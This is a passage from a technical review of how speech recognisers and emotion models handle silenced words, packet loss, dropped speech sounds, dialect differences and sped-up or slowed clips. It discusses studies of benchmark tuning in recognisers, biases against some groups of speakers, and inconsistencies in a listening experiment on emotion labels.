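That figure makes the model look better than it is. The captions are formulaic, and every missing word was one of the same 100 nouns. A plain language model given the correct preceding words, but no audio, predicted the missing noun 34% of the time, or 45% when the researchers counted only its predictions from that set. Context and the small set of possible words can therefore explain nearly all of the restoration.

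In a follow-up, *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking*, Srinivasan, Metze and colleagues (2020) silenced random words instead. The recovery rate fell from 36.5% when a fifth of the words were missing to 24.7% when three fifths were, since each gap then had less context around it. A model trained without gaps recovered almost nothing, for example 4.3% of nouns and 0.7% of verbs, although it also had access to the photograph. The recognisers handled silence better than white noise, recovering 36.6% of words with silence and 33.1% with noise at the mildest level, whereas people fill gaps most readily when they contain noise. A recogniser trained on silent gaps can treat exact silence as a signal that a word is missing, which is useful in a laboratory but works poorly on a noisy street.

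Of the kinds of word tested, numbers were the easiest to restore, at 56.7% from audio alone, probably because the numbers in captions are mostly small, as in "two dogs" or "three children". A high recovery rate for numbers therefore doesn't prove anything improper unless the tester also checks how easy the numbers were to guess.

Extra information can help models restore silenced words. In the first study, adding the photograph raised the recovery rate for silenced nouns from 46.0% to 57.8%, but with the wrong photograph it fell far below the audio-only rate. *Read My Lips (2026)* describes a system that regenerates silenced speech from video of the speaker's mouth. In one example, the system produced "gullet of wax paper" from lip movements alone, and the correct "candle out of wax paper" only with the help of a language model.

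A recogniser can also complete a word from only part of it. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors (2025)* tested WhisperX, a tool built on Whisper, on recorded slips of the tongue. WhisperX wrote the intended word much more often when the speaker broke off partway through the mistake than when they finished it. The gap was about 43 points for slips involving whole words. A half-spoken wrong word gives the model less audio that conflicts with the context.

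### Numbers that nobody could hear

A recogniser may restore a silenced "the" because it is good at English, but it is harder to explain how one restores a silenced "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts". *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 open recognisers restore silenced words like this, including Whisper large-v3, Cohere Transcribe, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, and Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers, who work at the voice-model company Hume AI, suspected that some recognisers had become tuned to the sound of public benchmarks.

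They used forced alignment to find spoken numbers in LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament). They silenced each number with 120 milliseconds of padding, along with any repetition of it in the same clip. They left out "one" because it is too easy to guess. They counted how often a recogniser still wrote the exact number. On LibriSpeech the top models did so about 40% of the time. On VoxPopuli, Cohere's model did so 27% of the time, Higgs Audio 15%, Canary-Qwen 14% and Granite 10%.

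Some of this must be honest guessing, and the study has several controls for it. The first compares the silenced-number clip with a completely silent one. The researchers supply the correct transcript around the number and measure how probable the model finds the number in each case:

audio lift = [log p(number | clip with the number silenced) − log p(number | silent clip)] / characters in the number

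The silent clip shows what the model would guess from the words of the transcript alone. A positive lift means something in the remaining audio made the number more likely. Cohere's model had an average lift of 1.52 on VoxPopuli, which multiplies the probability of a two-character number such as "50" by e^(2 × 1.52), or about 21.

A positive lift isn't suspicious in itself, because a good recogniser may use the words after the gap, such as "experts", which are still in the audio. To rule out this explanation, the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the same sentences in different voices, silenced the same numbers, and measured the lift again. Only the voice changes across each row of this table.

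| Recogniser | Original recording | Clone of a VoxPopuli test speaker | Clone of a new parliamentary speaker | Generic synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Higgs Audio | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Whisper's lift rises in the cleaner synthetic voices, as expected of a model that uses the audible words. The lift for Cohere and Canary-Qwen falls by a third to two thirds when the voice no longer comes from the benchmark. A person's voice contains no information about whether they said 50 or 70, so transcription skill can't explain the drop. The cloned test speaker was always someone other than the person in the original clip, so the models were responding to something the benchmark's recordings have in common.

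A further check covers 92 silenced numbers. For 62 of them, the models gave the right answer a very low probability without any audio. Guessing should work less well on these 62, yet Cohere's rate rose from 27% to 36% and Canary-Qwen's from 14% to 24%.

The result is weaker on fresh recordings. Lebryk and colleagues collected parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after every model's training had ended. Cohere's model wrote 7.4% of the silenced numbers in these speeches, against 18.5% on a matched part of VoxPopuli. Canary-Qwen wrote 6.2% in the new speeches and 5.1% on VoxPopuli, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and most of the other models' rates differed by only a few points. The sentences also differed between the two sets, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with cloned voices. Overall, the effect seems clear for Cohere and Canary-Qwen and faint or absent in the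 rest. Much of the 40% on LibriSpeech is probably ordinary guessing, since rates on new audiobook recordings were only slightly lower.

Other results in the study strengthen the case for tuning. VoxPopuli's transcripts contain errors, and the six recognisers with the lowest WER on it reproduced those errors 18 to 30% of the time, while the other five did so at most 10% of the time. Speakers often open with "Thank you, Mr President", which the transcripts leave out. Five of the models also always left it out, but wrote it 67 to 100% of the time when the researchers cut the clip down to that phrase. These models could transcribe the words but omitted them when the recording sounded like VoxPopuli.

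It is unknown why the models copy errors in the reference transcripts. In the commonly used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models did no better on those speakers. The copying matters for distortion tests because most of them start from public recordings, as Speech Robust Bench does with LibriSpeech. Adding noise stopped Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Higgs Audio from copying reference errors, but Cohere's model copied 29% of them with or without noise. A low error rate on a distorted copy of a well-known benchmark may therefore partly reflect the model's familiarity with that benchmark.

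### When the missing word is the answer

Speech LLMs face a similar choice, because they can answer, refuse or ask the speaker to repeat. Huang and colleagues gave seven models a short recording and a written question about it. Noise covered either a function word, which left the question answerable, or the answer itself. In one recording, a speaker says that Boston is their favourite city, just after someone else has mentioned Miami. With "Boston" masked, all the models in the published example named a different city.

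When the answer is missing from the audio, a model gets 1 point for asking about the missing information, 0.5 for a plain "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. On a set of conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% correctly when the answer was audible and scored 63.0% when it wasn't. GPT-4o scored 91.5% and 25.4%, and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77.3% and 1.0%. On longer and messier recordings, Gemini's score for missing answers dropped to 11.2%. Most models were better at noticing the problem when a wider stretch around the answer was masked. A brief gap is riskier because the sentence around it still sounds complete.

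These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The prompt also told them to answer the question and didn't mention asking for clarification, which probably lowers the scores. The accuracy figure averages the untouched recordings with those that lost a function word, so it doesn't measure how much losing that word mattered.

### Gaps that ignore word boundaries

Outside the laboratory, gaps rarely fall exactly on the word "the". One cause is the speech detectors from the previous section, which can discard whispered words. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, the recogniser Qwen left out 32.2% of whispered words with its detector at the default settings and 5.7% with relaxed ones. Internet calls also lose speech because they carry it in short packets, often 20 milliseconds each, and packets that arrive late or not at all leave gaps.

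Rajendran and Zou made an early attempt to imitate this in 2022 by silencing random chunks of LibriSpeech recordings. They plotted WER against the length of the chunks, with 100 chunks in each recording, and then against the number of chunks, with the length fixed at 100. They don't give a unit for the length. If it is in samples, as in the toolkit they used, each chunk lasted about 6 milliseconds, far shorter than a word, and 100 of them removed at most 0.6 seconds. HuBERT made fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0, but the two models differed in size, as in the speed test. Both models are pretrained to predict hidden stretches of speech, so their training already includes small gaps.

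Real packet loss comes in bursts, which random dropping rarely produces. If each packet has an independent 20% chance of being lost, a ten-second recording of 500 packets contains a run of six or more lost packets about once in 40 recordings (500 × 0.8 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.026). *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment (2026)* uses loss patterns from a 2022 competition, which include bursts of up to 28 frames and recordings that lose 70.5% of their audio.

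The length of the longest burst strongly affects recognition. *UniPASE (2026)* presents a system that repairs damaged speech and tests it on recordings from a 2024 packet-loss competition. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.25% on the clean versions and 18.10% on the damaged ones.

| Longest run of lost packets | Approximate duration | WER on damaged audio | WER after repair by *UniPASE* |
|---|---|---|---|
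| Up to 6 | Up to 0.12 s | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 6–25 | 0.12–0.5 s | 16.2% | 11.1% |
| 25–50 | 0.5–1 s | 27.3% | 18.6% |
| 50–150 | 1–3 s | 32.8% | 28.3% |

Whisper handles gaps about as long as Warren's cough without repair. Errors increase once a gap is long enough to remove a whole word, and when a gap lasts a second or more, the repair has little information to use. Errors also increase with the share of lost packets, from a WER of 11.3% when less than 10% were missing to 34.6% when more than 40% were.

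These scores use the full original transcript, so they improve when a repair system restores words correctly, but they don't distinguish a wrong guess from a gap. Repair can also make speech harder to transcribe. Another system in the comparison, LLaSE-G1, raised Whisper's WER from 18.10% on the damaged audio to 31.46%. Even the best system produces smooth speech where it can't know the words. For bursts of one to three seconds, its repaired audio had an automatic quality rating of 4.13, close to the 4.22 for clean speech, but more than a quarter of the words were wrong. A recogniser or speech LLM that receives the repaired audio can't use silence to detect that something is missing.

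## Dropping single speech sounds

The smallest deletion in the IEMOCAP distortion study cuts out one speech sound, which removes perhaps 50 milliseconds of audio and leaves part of every word in place. It is meant to imitate casual American speech, but speakers drop sounds only in certain positions and change the sounds next to them, so a cut imitates some of these habits much better than others.

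### The five rules

Jaiswal and Mower Provost cite a history of English consonant clusters and *Automatic Detection of “g-dropping” in American English Using Forced Alignment* (Yuan and Liberman, 2011) in support of their rules. Each rule specifies a sound and its neighbours. A later version of the study, in the doctoral thesis *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (Jaiswal, 2023), uses bold to mark the sound that each rule removes.

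| Rule | Example | After the cut | What speakers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "h" before a vowel | "heating" | "eating" | Americans drop it mainly in weak words ("tell 'im") |
| "d" of "nd", when the next word starts with a consonant | "and lock" | "an' lock" | Much the same, in most varieties of English |
| "t" between consonants, when the next word starts with one | "front door" | "fron' door" | Much the same, in most varieties of English |
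| "r" between a vowel and a consonant | "cart" | "cat" or "cot", with a trace of "r" | Some dialects drop it and lengthen the vowel |
| "g" of "-ing" | "heating" | Depends on the software | Swap one nasal for another ("heatin'") |

To apply a rule, software uses forced alignment at the level of sounds. A pronouncing dictionary lists "front" as five sounds ending in "n" and "t", and the aligner finds when each one starts and ends. The software looks for a "t" between a consonant and a word that starts with a consonant. It then cuts out the "t" the same way it cuts out a whole word.

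Timing errors matter more for single sounds than for words. The newest version of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a widely used program, places boundaries with a mean error below 15 milliseconds. If both ends of a 50-millisecond "t" are off by that much, up to 30 milliseconds of it could remain, perhaps including the small burst that makes it sound like a "t".

An aligner with one pronunciation per word also marks every sound in that pronunciation, even those the speaker dropped. If an actor said "fron' door", the aligner still marks a short "t" somewhere, and the cut removes a piece of the "n" or "d" instead. Yuan and Liberman's method avoids this for words ending in "-ing" by listing both pronunciations, "-ing" and "-in'", and selecting the more probable one. Its selections matched native listeners' choices 79 to 90% of the time, about as often as the listeners agreed with one another.

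The same approach works much less well for "t" and "d". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compared an aligner's choices with two people's on 2,714 words. The aligner agreed with one person 64% of the time and with the other 41%, while the two people agreed with each other only 60% of the time. A final "t" can be fully spoken, faint or absent, with no clear point where it counts as dropped.

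### How close the cuts come to real speech

Most speakers pronounce the "ng" in "talking" as a single nasal sound made at the back of the mouth, so an aligner has no separate "g" to cut. "Talkin'" replaces that sound with the "n" made behind the teeth rather than dropping a "g". Removing the whole nasal from "talking" leaves something like "talkih", and removing its last part leaves a shorter "ng".

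Changing "-ing" to "-in'" also changes the vowel. Yuan and Liberman trained an acoustic model on each ending, and the two models differed more in the vowel than in the nasal. In their listening test, native Mandarin speakers, whose language has both nasals but lacks the English vowel, were much worse than native English speakers at telling the endings apart.

Speakers also make this swap only in unstressed syllables, so "sing" never becomes "sin". In recorded conversations, 40 Americans said "tryin'" 71% of the time and "somethin'" 28%, but "everythin'" only 1%. One speaker used the "-in'" form 2% of the time and another 61%. As written, the IEMOCAP rule doesn't depend on stress or the word, so it would treat "sing", "trying" and "everything" alike.

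The rules for "t" and "d" are closer to real speech. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reviews what makes speakers drop these sounds. Speakers drop them more often before a consonant than before a vowel or pause, and the IEMOCAP rules include this condition. They also drop them more in unstressed syllables, after "s", and in the ending "n't", and less when the sound marks the past tense.

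The rules ignore whether the final consonant is a past-tense ending, so they can change the tense by turning "I missed my bus" into "I miss my bus". In standard and Appalachian English, the next sound has a larger effect than the past-tense condition. The reverse is true in the Southern working-class speech of both white and African American speakers.

A speaker who drops a sound often changes the sounds next to it. Some speakers pronounce "fists" with one long "s", and many turn the "n" of "handbag" into an "m" once the "d" is gone. In dialects that drop "r", the vowel of "cart" is long and has no "r" quality. An American who says the "r" curls the tongue during the vowel, so cutting the "r" from the recording leaves a vowel that still has "r" quality. Many aligner dictionaries treat the vowel and "r" of "turn" as one sound, so a rule that deletes "r" has no separate "r" to cut.

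The rule mixes up two dialects when it drops "h". Many speakers in England drop "h" from any word, and Bailey (2016) studied this as a feature of British English in *Automatic Detection of Sociolinguistic Variation Using Forced Alignment*. An American saying "eating" for "heating" would sound odd.

Real reductions may also leave traces of the missing sound. Mojarad and Tang trained a small classifier on wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper representations of the "n" in words where speakers had dropped a following "t" or "d". The classifier then distinguished "nt" words from "nd" words in full pronunciations with about 94 to 95% accuracy at best.

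They conclude that the reduced words keep cues to the missing sound. However, both models had processed the whole utterance, so their features for the "n" could include information about the rest of the word and sentence. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, but words apparently could, so the classifier may partly have recognised common words such as "and".

### Recogniser errors by group and by sound

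Dropped sounds matter for fairness because they are more common in some dialects than others. In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke tested five commercial recognisers on American speakers and found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it comes more from pronunciation than from grammar or vocabulary.

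Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) controlled the wording in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* by having 16 speakers from Washington State read words in the sentence "write … today". Four commercial recognisers transcribed the recordings in 2022.

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
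| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

With four speakers in each group, one person who is hard to transcribe could change the results in a row. Scott and colleagues also labelled eleven features of pronunciation, including dropped "r" and reduced consonant clusters such as "tes'" for "test". The features most clearly linked to errors were differences in vowels, such as whether "pin" and "pen" sound alike, and cutting out consonants does not change these.

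Mojarad and Tang measured the effect of dropped consonants more directly in African American English, a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), they ran a large wav2vec 2.0 model on interviews recorded in Washington, DC, in 1968 and 1969. Utterances with a reduced consonant cluster had a word error rate 2.6 points higher than those with the full pronunciation, and using "-in'" in place of "-ing" added 4.0 points.

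One reason may be that shorter words are easier to confuse. "Tes" is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". Adding a language model cut the share of errors that were near neighbours of this kind from 7.9% to 3.3%. But the penalties for reduced clusters and "-in'" remained, at 3.1 and 3.0 points, even though Mojarad and Tang trained the language model on transcripts that included the same interviews.

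Their larger study, from November 2026, covers 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. It compares reduced consonant clusters with a grammatical feature, the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences like "She happy".

| Recogniser | Overall WER | Odds ratio for getting the word right, full against reduced cluster | Added WER with a reduced cluster | Added WER with a missing "is" or "are" |
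|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 1.23 | 0.5 points | 11.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 2.9 points | 13.0 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 1.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Kaldi, more training data | 55.3% | 2.16 | 0.3 points | 13.6 points |
| Kaldi, less training data | 56.4% | 2.14 | 0.8 points | 9.7 points |

Kaldi is an older toolkit that combines separate models of sound and language. If a recogniser gets a reduced word right half the time, an odds ratio of 2.16 means that it gets the full pronunciation right 68% of the time. In a ten-word sentence, though, losing 18 points of accuracy on one word adds only 1.8 points to the WER. The figures in the fourth column are therefore small, and only the one for wav2vec 2.0 large is statistically significant. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because an aligner labelled which clusters were reduced,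 and its mistakes put some clusters in the wrong group.

The transcripts also standardise one feature but not the other. They spell "tes'" as "test", so a recogniser that writes "tes" is marked wrong. They leave out an "is" that the speaker didn't say, so a recogniser that adds it is also marked wrong. Based on a quick look at the outputs, Mojarad and Tang think that wav2vec 2.0 often writes "tes" and "dat" as spoken, while Whisper and Kaldi more often write a standard word. Some of the errors counted against wav2vec 2.0 may therefore be accurate transcriptions of what the speaker said.

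Whisper tiny is the smallest Whisper model, and the other models tested are several years old, so the best current recognisers should make far fewer errors overall. They are less certain to close the gap between dialects, because in this study the larger or better-trained model in each family had a lower overall WER but was not consistently less sensitive to either feature.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight datasets, they measured the gap in word error rate between standard accents and the accent with the highest rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. Most of the accents belong to people who learned English as a second language, so this is indirect evidence about dialects such as African American English.

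### One sound or a whole dialect

Cutting one sound from a recording leaves the speaker, microphone and sentence the same, so any new error must come from the missing sound or the join. Dialect recordings don't isolate the sound's effect, because an utterance with "tes'" and one with "test" usually differ in other ways too. Mojarad and Tang adjust statistically for the speaker and, where possible, the word, but speakers who drop sounds may also have vowels that the recogniser handles badly.

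In an experiment described in Mojarad and Tang's probing study, Gessinger and colleagues covered or replaced sounds in real and invented English words. wav2vec 2.0 recovered the missing sounds better than Whisper, especially in real words, where it could use the rest of the word. The models had more trouble with gaps filled with noise than with silent gaps, whereas people find silent gaps harder.

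Dialect recordings, by contrast, contain the adjusted vowels, the grammar and the natural frequency of each feature. None of the five rules would produce "She happy", and neither would the study's word-dropping rule, because "is" and "are" aren't among the six words it drops. Even if a recogniser passed every sound-dropping test, its WER could still rise by ten or more points on such sentences.

Many people say both "front door" and "fron' door", so testers could combine the two methods by cutting the "t" from a speaker's full version and comparing the result with the same speaker's natural reduced version. Any difference in errors would show how much the adjustments to neighbouring sounds matter. None of these studies made that comparison.

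### Slips of the tongue

Slips of the tongue fall between artificial cuts and dialect features. They happen in natural speech, but they usually affect one sound or word, and the intended word is nearly always clear. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* tested WhisperX, running Whisper large-v2, on podcasts containing 5,300 labelled slips, such as "abit" for "about". The sound slips include substitutions, additions and omissions.

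| Type of slip | Wrote the intended word | Wrote what the speaker said | Wrote something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more sounds in a word | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| A whole wrong word | 43% | 31% | 26% |

The researchers count the first two outcomes as accurate, which gives 83% for sound slips and 74% for word slips. These figures are approximate because a program sorted the outcomes, and it was right in about 85% of the cases they checked. The podcasts also lack full human transcripts, so there is no ordinary WER for comparison, and some of the 17% of sound slips not counted as accurate may involve words that WhisperX would have got wrong anyway.

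The position of the wrong sound in the word made no significant difference. When speakers corrected themselves, WhisperX transcribed the intended word more often, but for whole-word slips it also made more errors of the third kind, perhaps because the wrong word and its correction compete.

WhisperX transcribed only 2% of the mispronunciations, so it would be nearly useless to a speech therapist who needs a record of them. The difference between the rows also suggests that cuts will do the most harm when they leave ordinary English. A recogniser will probably correct "fron' door" to "front door", but "eating" and "I miss my bus" give it much less evidence that a sound is missing.

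## How the distortions change the emotion people hear

Emotion labels record what listeners hear, so a distortion can make a stored label wrong. Suppose IEMOCAP's raters gave a clip an average activation of 2.9, which counts as mid, but new listeners find a slowed version calmer and rate it 2.4, which counts as low. Scoring against the stored label would mark a model wrong for answering "low", as the new listeners did, and right for answering "mid", which misses the change they heard.

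Developers who train emotion recognisers on altered recordings usually assume that the original emotion labels still apply, which only listeners can test. *Comparative Analysis of Mel-Frequency Cepstral Coefficients and Wavelet Based Audio Signal Processing* (2024) treats keeping the original labels as crucial, and changes speed and pitch on the assumption that they still fit. *SpectroFusion-ViT* (2026) stretches clips in time by factors of 1.1 and 1.2, and *A Novel Hybrid Deep Learning Technique for Speech Emotion Detection* (2025) uses factors from 0.7 to 0.9.

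### The listening experiment

Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested it on 900 IEMOCAP clips. They drew 100 clips from each of nine groups, one for each combination of low, mid or high activation with low, mid or high valence, so that calm, happy speech appeared as often as excited, unhappy speech. In each group, 30 clips were unusually short or long. The 900 clips were split evenly between male and female speakers.

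Each clip had ten altered versions. Four had a background sound, such as rain or a creaking door, and six had a randomly chosen distortion. Matching each altered version with its original gave 9,000 pairs.

The listeners were 147 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All said they were native English speakers from the United States, and they had to pass a short test on the difference between activation and valence. Three workers judged whether the two clips in each pair conveyed the same emotion. Those who heard a difference in activation or valence also rated the altered clip on both scales from 1 to 5. The majority answer became the clip's label.

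"Same" was therefore the quicker answer, which could tempt a hurried worker. So Jaiswal and Mower Provost paid bonuses for time spent and threw out the work of anyone who answered in less time than the two clips took to play. They also planted trick pairs, and dismissed workers who reported a difference between two copies of the same clip or no difference when noise had made one clip incomprehensible. The failure rate across all the checks was 8%.

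The incomprehensible pair is a questionable check, because a worker could reasonably think that heavy noise reveals nothing new about the speaker's emotion and answer "same". Removing these workers leaves a group somewhat more inclined to treat damaged sound as changed emotion.

### Which distortions changed the emotion

For each distortion, the published results give the share of clips that people heard as different in activation and the share they heard as different in valence. The 2021 and 2023 versions of the study differ on which share is which, so this table keeps the published order.

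| Distortion | First share | Second share | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stretch at 1.25× | 1% | 0% | Perception-retaining |
| Dropped words | 1% | 0% | Perception-retaining |
| Dropped sounds | 1% | 0% | Perception-retaining |
| Fade in | 4% | 1% | Perception-retaining |
| Fade out | 4% | 0% | Perception-retaining |
| Reverberation | 4% | 1% | Perception-retaining |
| Filler alone | 6% | 3% | Perception-altering |
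| Filler with long pauses | 10% | 6% | Perception-altering |
| Whole clip at 1.25× | 13% | 3% | Perception-altering |
| Whole clip at 0.75× | 28% | 6% | Perception-altering |
| Raised pitch | 22% | 7% | Perception-altering |
| Lowered pitch | 29% | 10% | Perception-altering |
| Added laughter | 16% | 17% | Perception-altering |
| Added crying | 20% | 22% | Perception-altering |

Background sounds changed the emotion in at most 5% of clips, even when they were as loud as the voice.

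These figures are the share of clips that the majority of listeners marked as different in emotion, as the 2021 version says. The caption of the 2023 table instead describes them as the share of clips whose difference in emotion listeners could not perceive. That doesn't make sense, because it would mean that dropping a "the" changed the emotion of 99% of clips, while slowing the whole clip changed only 72%.

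Some clips may have changed on both scales, so the share that changed on at least one is between the larger figure and the sum of the two. That is 28 to 34% of slowed clips and 13 to 16% of sped-up clips.

Jaiswal and Mower Provost use these results to sort the distortions into the two groups in the last column. They advise against training or testing on clips from the perception-altering group with their original labels.

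The split is by kind of distortion, so it is wrong for many individual clips. At least 66% of the slowed clips kept their emotion, and about 4% of the faded ones didn't. A tester who wanted slowed speech could have people listen to each clip and keep those whose emotion sounded the same, or collect new labels for the rest.

### How firm the split is

Some of the figures are less precise than they look because they rest on only a handful of clips. Each clip received six of ten distortions, counting laughter and crying separately, so each distortion went to about 900 × 6/10 = 540 clips. Fades, fillers, speed and pitch each had two variants, so each variant got about 270 clips if the split was even.

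On that estimate, the 4% for a fade is about 11 clips and the 6% for a filler on its own is about 16. The 95% confidence intervals, about 2 to 7% for the fade and 4 to 9% for the filler, overlap heavily. A difference of this size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the two distortions were equally harmless. Household sounds at the start of a clip fall between the two, at 5%, and Jaiswal and Mower Provost count them as perception-retaining without stating a cut-off. The boundary between the groups could easily have fallen elsewhere, although the gap between slowing a clip (about 76 of 270) and speeding it up (about 35) is much too large to be chance.

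Dropped words and dropped sounds were clearly among the safest distortions, each changing the emotion people heard in about five of 540 clips. These figures may slightly understate the effect, because many short utterances contain none of the six words that the method removes, and an "altered" clip with nothing removed would be identical to the original. Jaiswal and Mower Provost don't explain what they did with such clips.

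A majority vote can also hide a good deal of disagreement. If each worker independently had a 12% chance of hearing a different emotion in a faded clip, at least two of the three would do so for about 4% of clips, which matches the published share. If the workers nearly always agreed with each other, the share of individual judgements marked "different" would also be close to 4%.

The reported agreement doesn't settle this, because it also differs between versions. The 2021 version reports agreement in 79% of cases. The 2023 version reports 79% for activation and 76% for valence, but as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0.79 is strong. Plain agreement of 79% on the same-or-different question would be poor, because if a tenth of the answers were "different", two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time.

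Jaiswal and Mower Provost also looked for clips that were especially easy to change, and found no link with the speaker's gender, the clip's length or its original emotion. The sample is probably too small to rule out a link with emotion. Each variant has about 270 clips, or about 30 for each of the nine combinations of activation and valence. Even for slowed speech, that means about eight changed clips per combination.

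### Activation or valence

The versions conflict most on whether changing the speed of the whole clip makes a voice sound more or less excited, or more or less positive.

| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation changed, clip at 1.25× | 13% | 3% |
| Valence changed, clip at 1.25× | 3% | 13% |
| Activation changed, clip at 0.75× | 28% | 6% |
| Valence changed, clip at 0.75× | 6% | 28% |
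| Effect of faster speech on activation | Rises | Falls by 0.13 |
| Effect of added crying on activation | Rises | Falls by 0.43 |

The 2021 text labels both speed settings 1.25×, but the second must be 0.75×. The averages in the last two rows use a scale from −1 to 1. If −1 and 1 stand for ratings of 1 and 5, a fall of 0.13 is about a quarter of a point on the 1-to-5 scale.

Inconsistencies in the 2023 version make it doubtful that it corrects the 2021 one. Jaiswal and Mower Provost label the first column of the table as valence, but they treat it as activation when discussing laughter and raised pitch, and as valence when discussing crying, lowered pitch and speed. They also report that valence changed by an average of −0.13 in sped-up clips and −0.23 in slowed ones, but the table lists those averages under activation and gives −0.10 and −0.18 for valence. The simplest explanation is that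 someone swapped the two headings over the shares while revising the paper, then wrote part of the text from the swapped table. Jaiswal's thesis repeats the 2023 table and wording, so it isn't independent evidence.

The material also makes a large effect on valence unlikely. IEMOCAP's actors speak real sentences, and the words, which a change of pace leaves intact, often show whether the speaker is pleased or upset. It would be strange if slowing a line often changed how happy it sounded but hardly ever changed how calm or excited it sounded.

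The raw annotations would settle the matter, and Jaiswal and Mower Provost promised in 2021 to make them available.

### Other evidence on pace

In *A comparison of acoustic cues in music and speech*, Ilie and Thompson (2006) changed the rate, pitch and intensity (physical loudness) of 64 speech excerpts and had people rate them. Listeners judged fast speech as more energetic and less pleasant than slow speech. In other experiments, German and American listeners tended to hear artificially slowed German sentences as sad, and sped-up ones as angry, frightened or neutral. Anger and fear are higher in activation than sadness.

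These results support the 2021 version on the direction of the effect, since both lines of research find that faster speech sounds more excited. They support it less strongly on which scale changes more. Ilie and Thompson found that rate affected both, so a change in valence is plausible too. But voices convey valence much less clearly than activation when the words don't help, as Parada-Cabaleiro, Baird and colleagues also note in *The Perception of Emotions in Noisified Nonsense Speech* (2017).

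The labels "sad", "angry" and "frightened" also help explain why valence falls in the 2023 averages whether clips are sped up or slowed down. All three emotions are unpleasant, so both changes could lower valence. The labels don't explain why activation also falls in both cases, when it should fall in slowed clips and rise in sped-up ones.

One possible cause is a wrong sign in the table. If activation rose by 0.13 in the sped-up clips, the table would agree with the 2021 text and with Ilie and Thompson. Another possible cause is that different people rated the original and altered clips. The workers heard isolated clips and rated only the altered versions, so the original ratings presumably came from IEMOCAP's own raters, who watched the actors on video and followed each conversation from the start. If hearing a clip out of context makes it seem calmer, activation would fall after any alteration.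 Activation is still 0.10 higher in the sped-up clips than in the slowed ones, as expected.

It is also unclear whether the speed changes altered the pitch, as resampling does. The perceived emotion changed in nearly the same share of clips after slowing (28%) as after lowering the pitch (29%), which would fit resampling. But it changed in fewer clips after speeding up (13%) than after raising the pitch (22%), which is odd if speeding up also raised the pitch by the same factor. This comparison depends on the pitch labels in the table, 1.25× and 0.75×. In the text, Jaiswal and Mower Provost describe the shift as three half-octaves, or 18 semitones, which would be far larger.

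Recent experiments that changed pace but not pitch show that pace can affect what people hear even when they don't understand the words. *An Association Between Speech Rate and Politeness* (2026) reports four preregistered studies with a total of 369 participants. In the first, 102 Hebrew speakers listened to a message in Finnish at slightly different speeds and found the slower versions more compatible with politeness, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds a subtle link between speaking speed and politeness*. This result and Ilie and Thompson's both associate slower speech with something agreeable, though politeness isn't the same as valence. In contrast, the slowed IEMOCAP clips lost more valence than the sped-up ones.

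The size of the change may account for that. *Can you hear my age?*, a study of how old people think speakers are, mentions a preliminary test in which changing the speech rate by 20% made some voices sound "strange" to untrained listeners, while a 10% change did not. Jaiswal and Mower Provost changed the speed by 25%, so some of their workers may have been reacting to how odd the recording sounded. A voice slowed by a quarter can sound drunk or ill, and a person asked whether the emotion has changed may well answer yes.

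Viewers seem to notice when a video plays at 1.25× speed without thinking much worse of the speaker. In the first experiment in *Balancing speed and experience* (2025), viewers of a cooking video rated its distortion at 1.94 out of 5 at normal speed and 2.59 at 1.25×, although that rating partly reflects whether the playback seemed fast. Their rating of the speaker dropped from 4.44 to 4.24, just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment, with an economics video, the speaker's rating dropped from 4.14 to 3.93. These ratings measure opinions of the speaker, not the emotion heard in the voice, and the researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited for each of these experiments.

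In both versions, Jaiswal and Mower Provost advise against changing the speed of a whole clip by more than 5%, but the only speed changes their listeners heard were 25% faster and 25% slower. The limit is cautious, and the evidence on strange-sounding voices suggests that 10% might be safe too, but nobody in these studies measured how the share of changed emotions grows between 5% and 25%. They also advise speeding up no more than a quarter of a clip, which at 1.25× shortens the clip by 5%, the same figure as their whole-clip limit.

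### Loudness, pauses and noise

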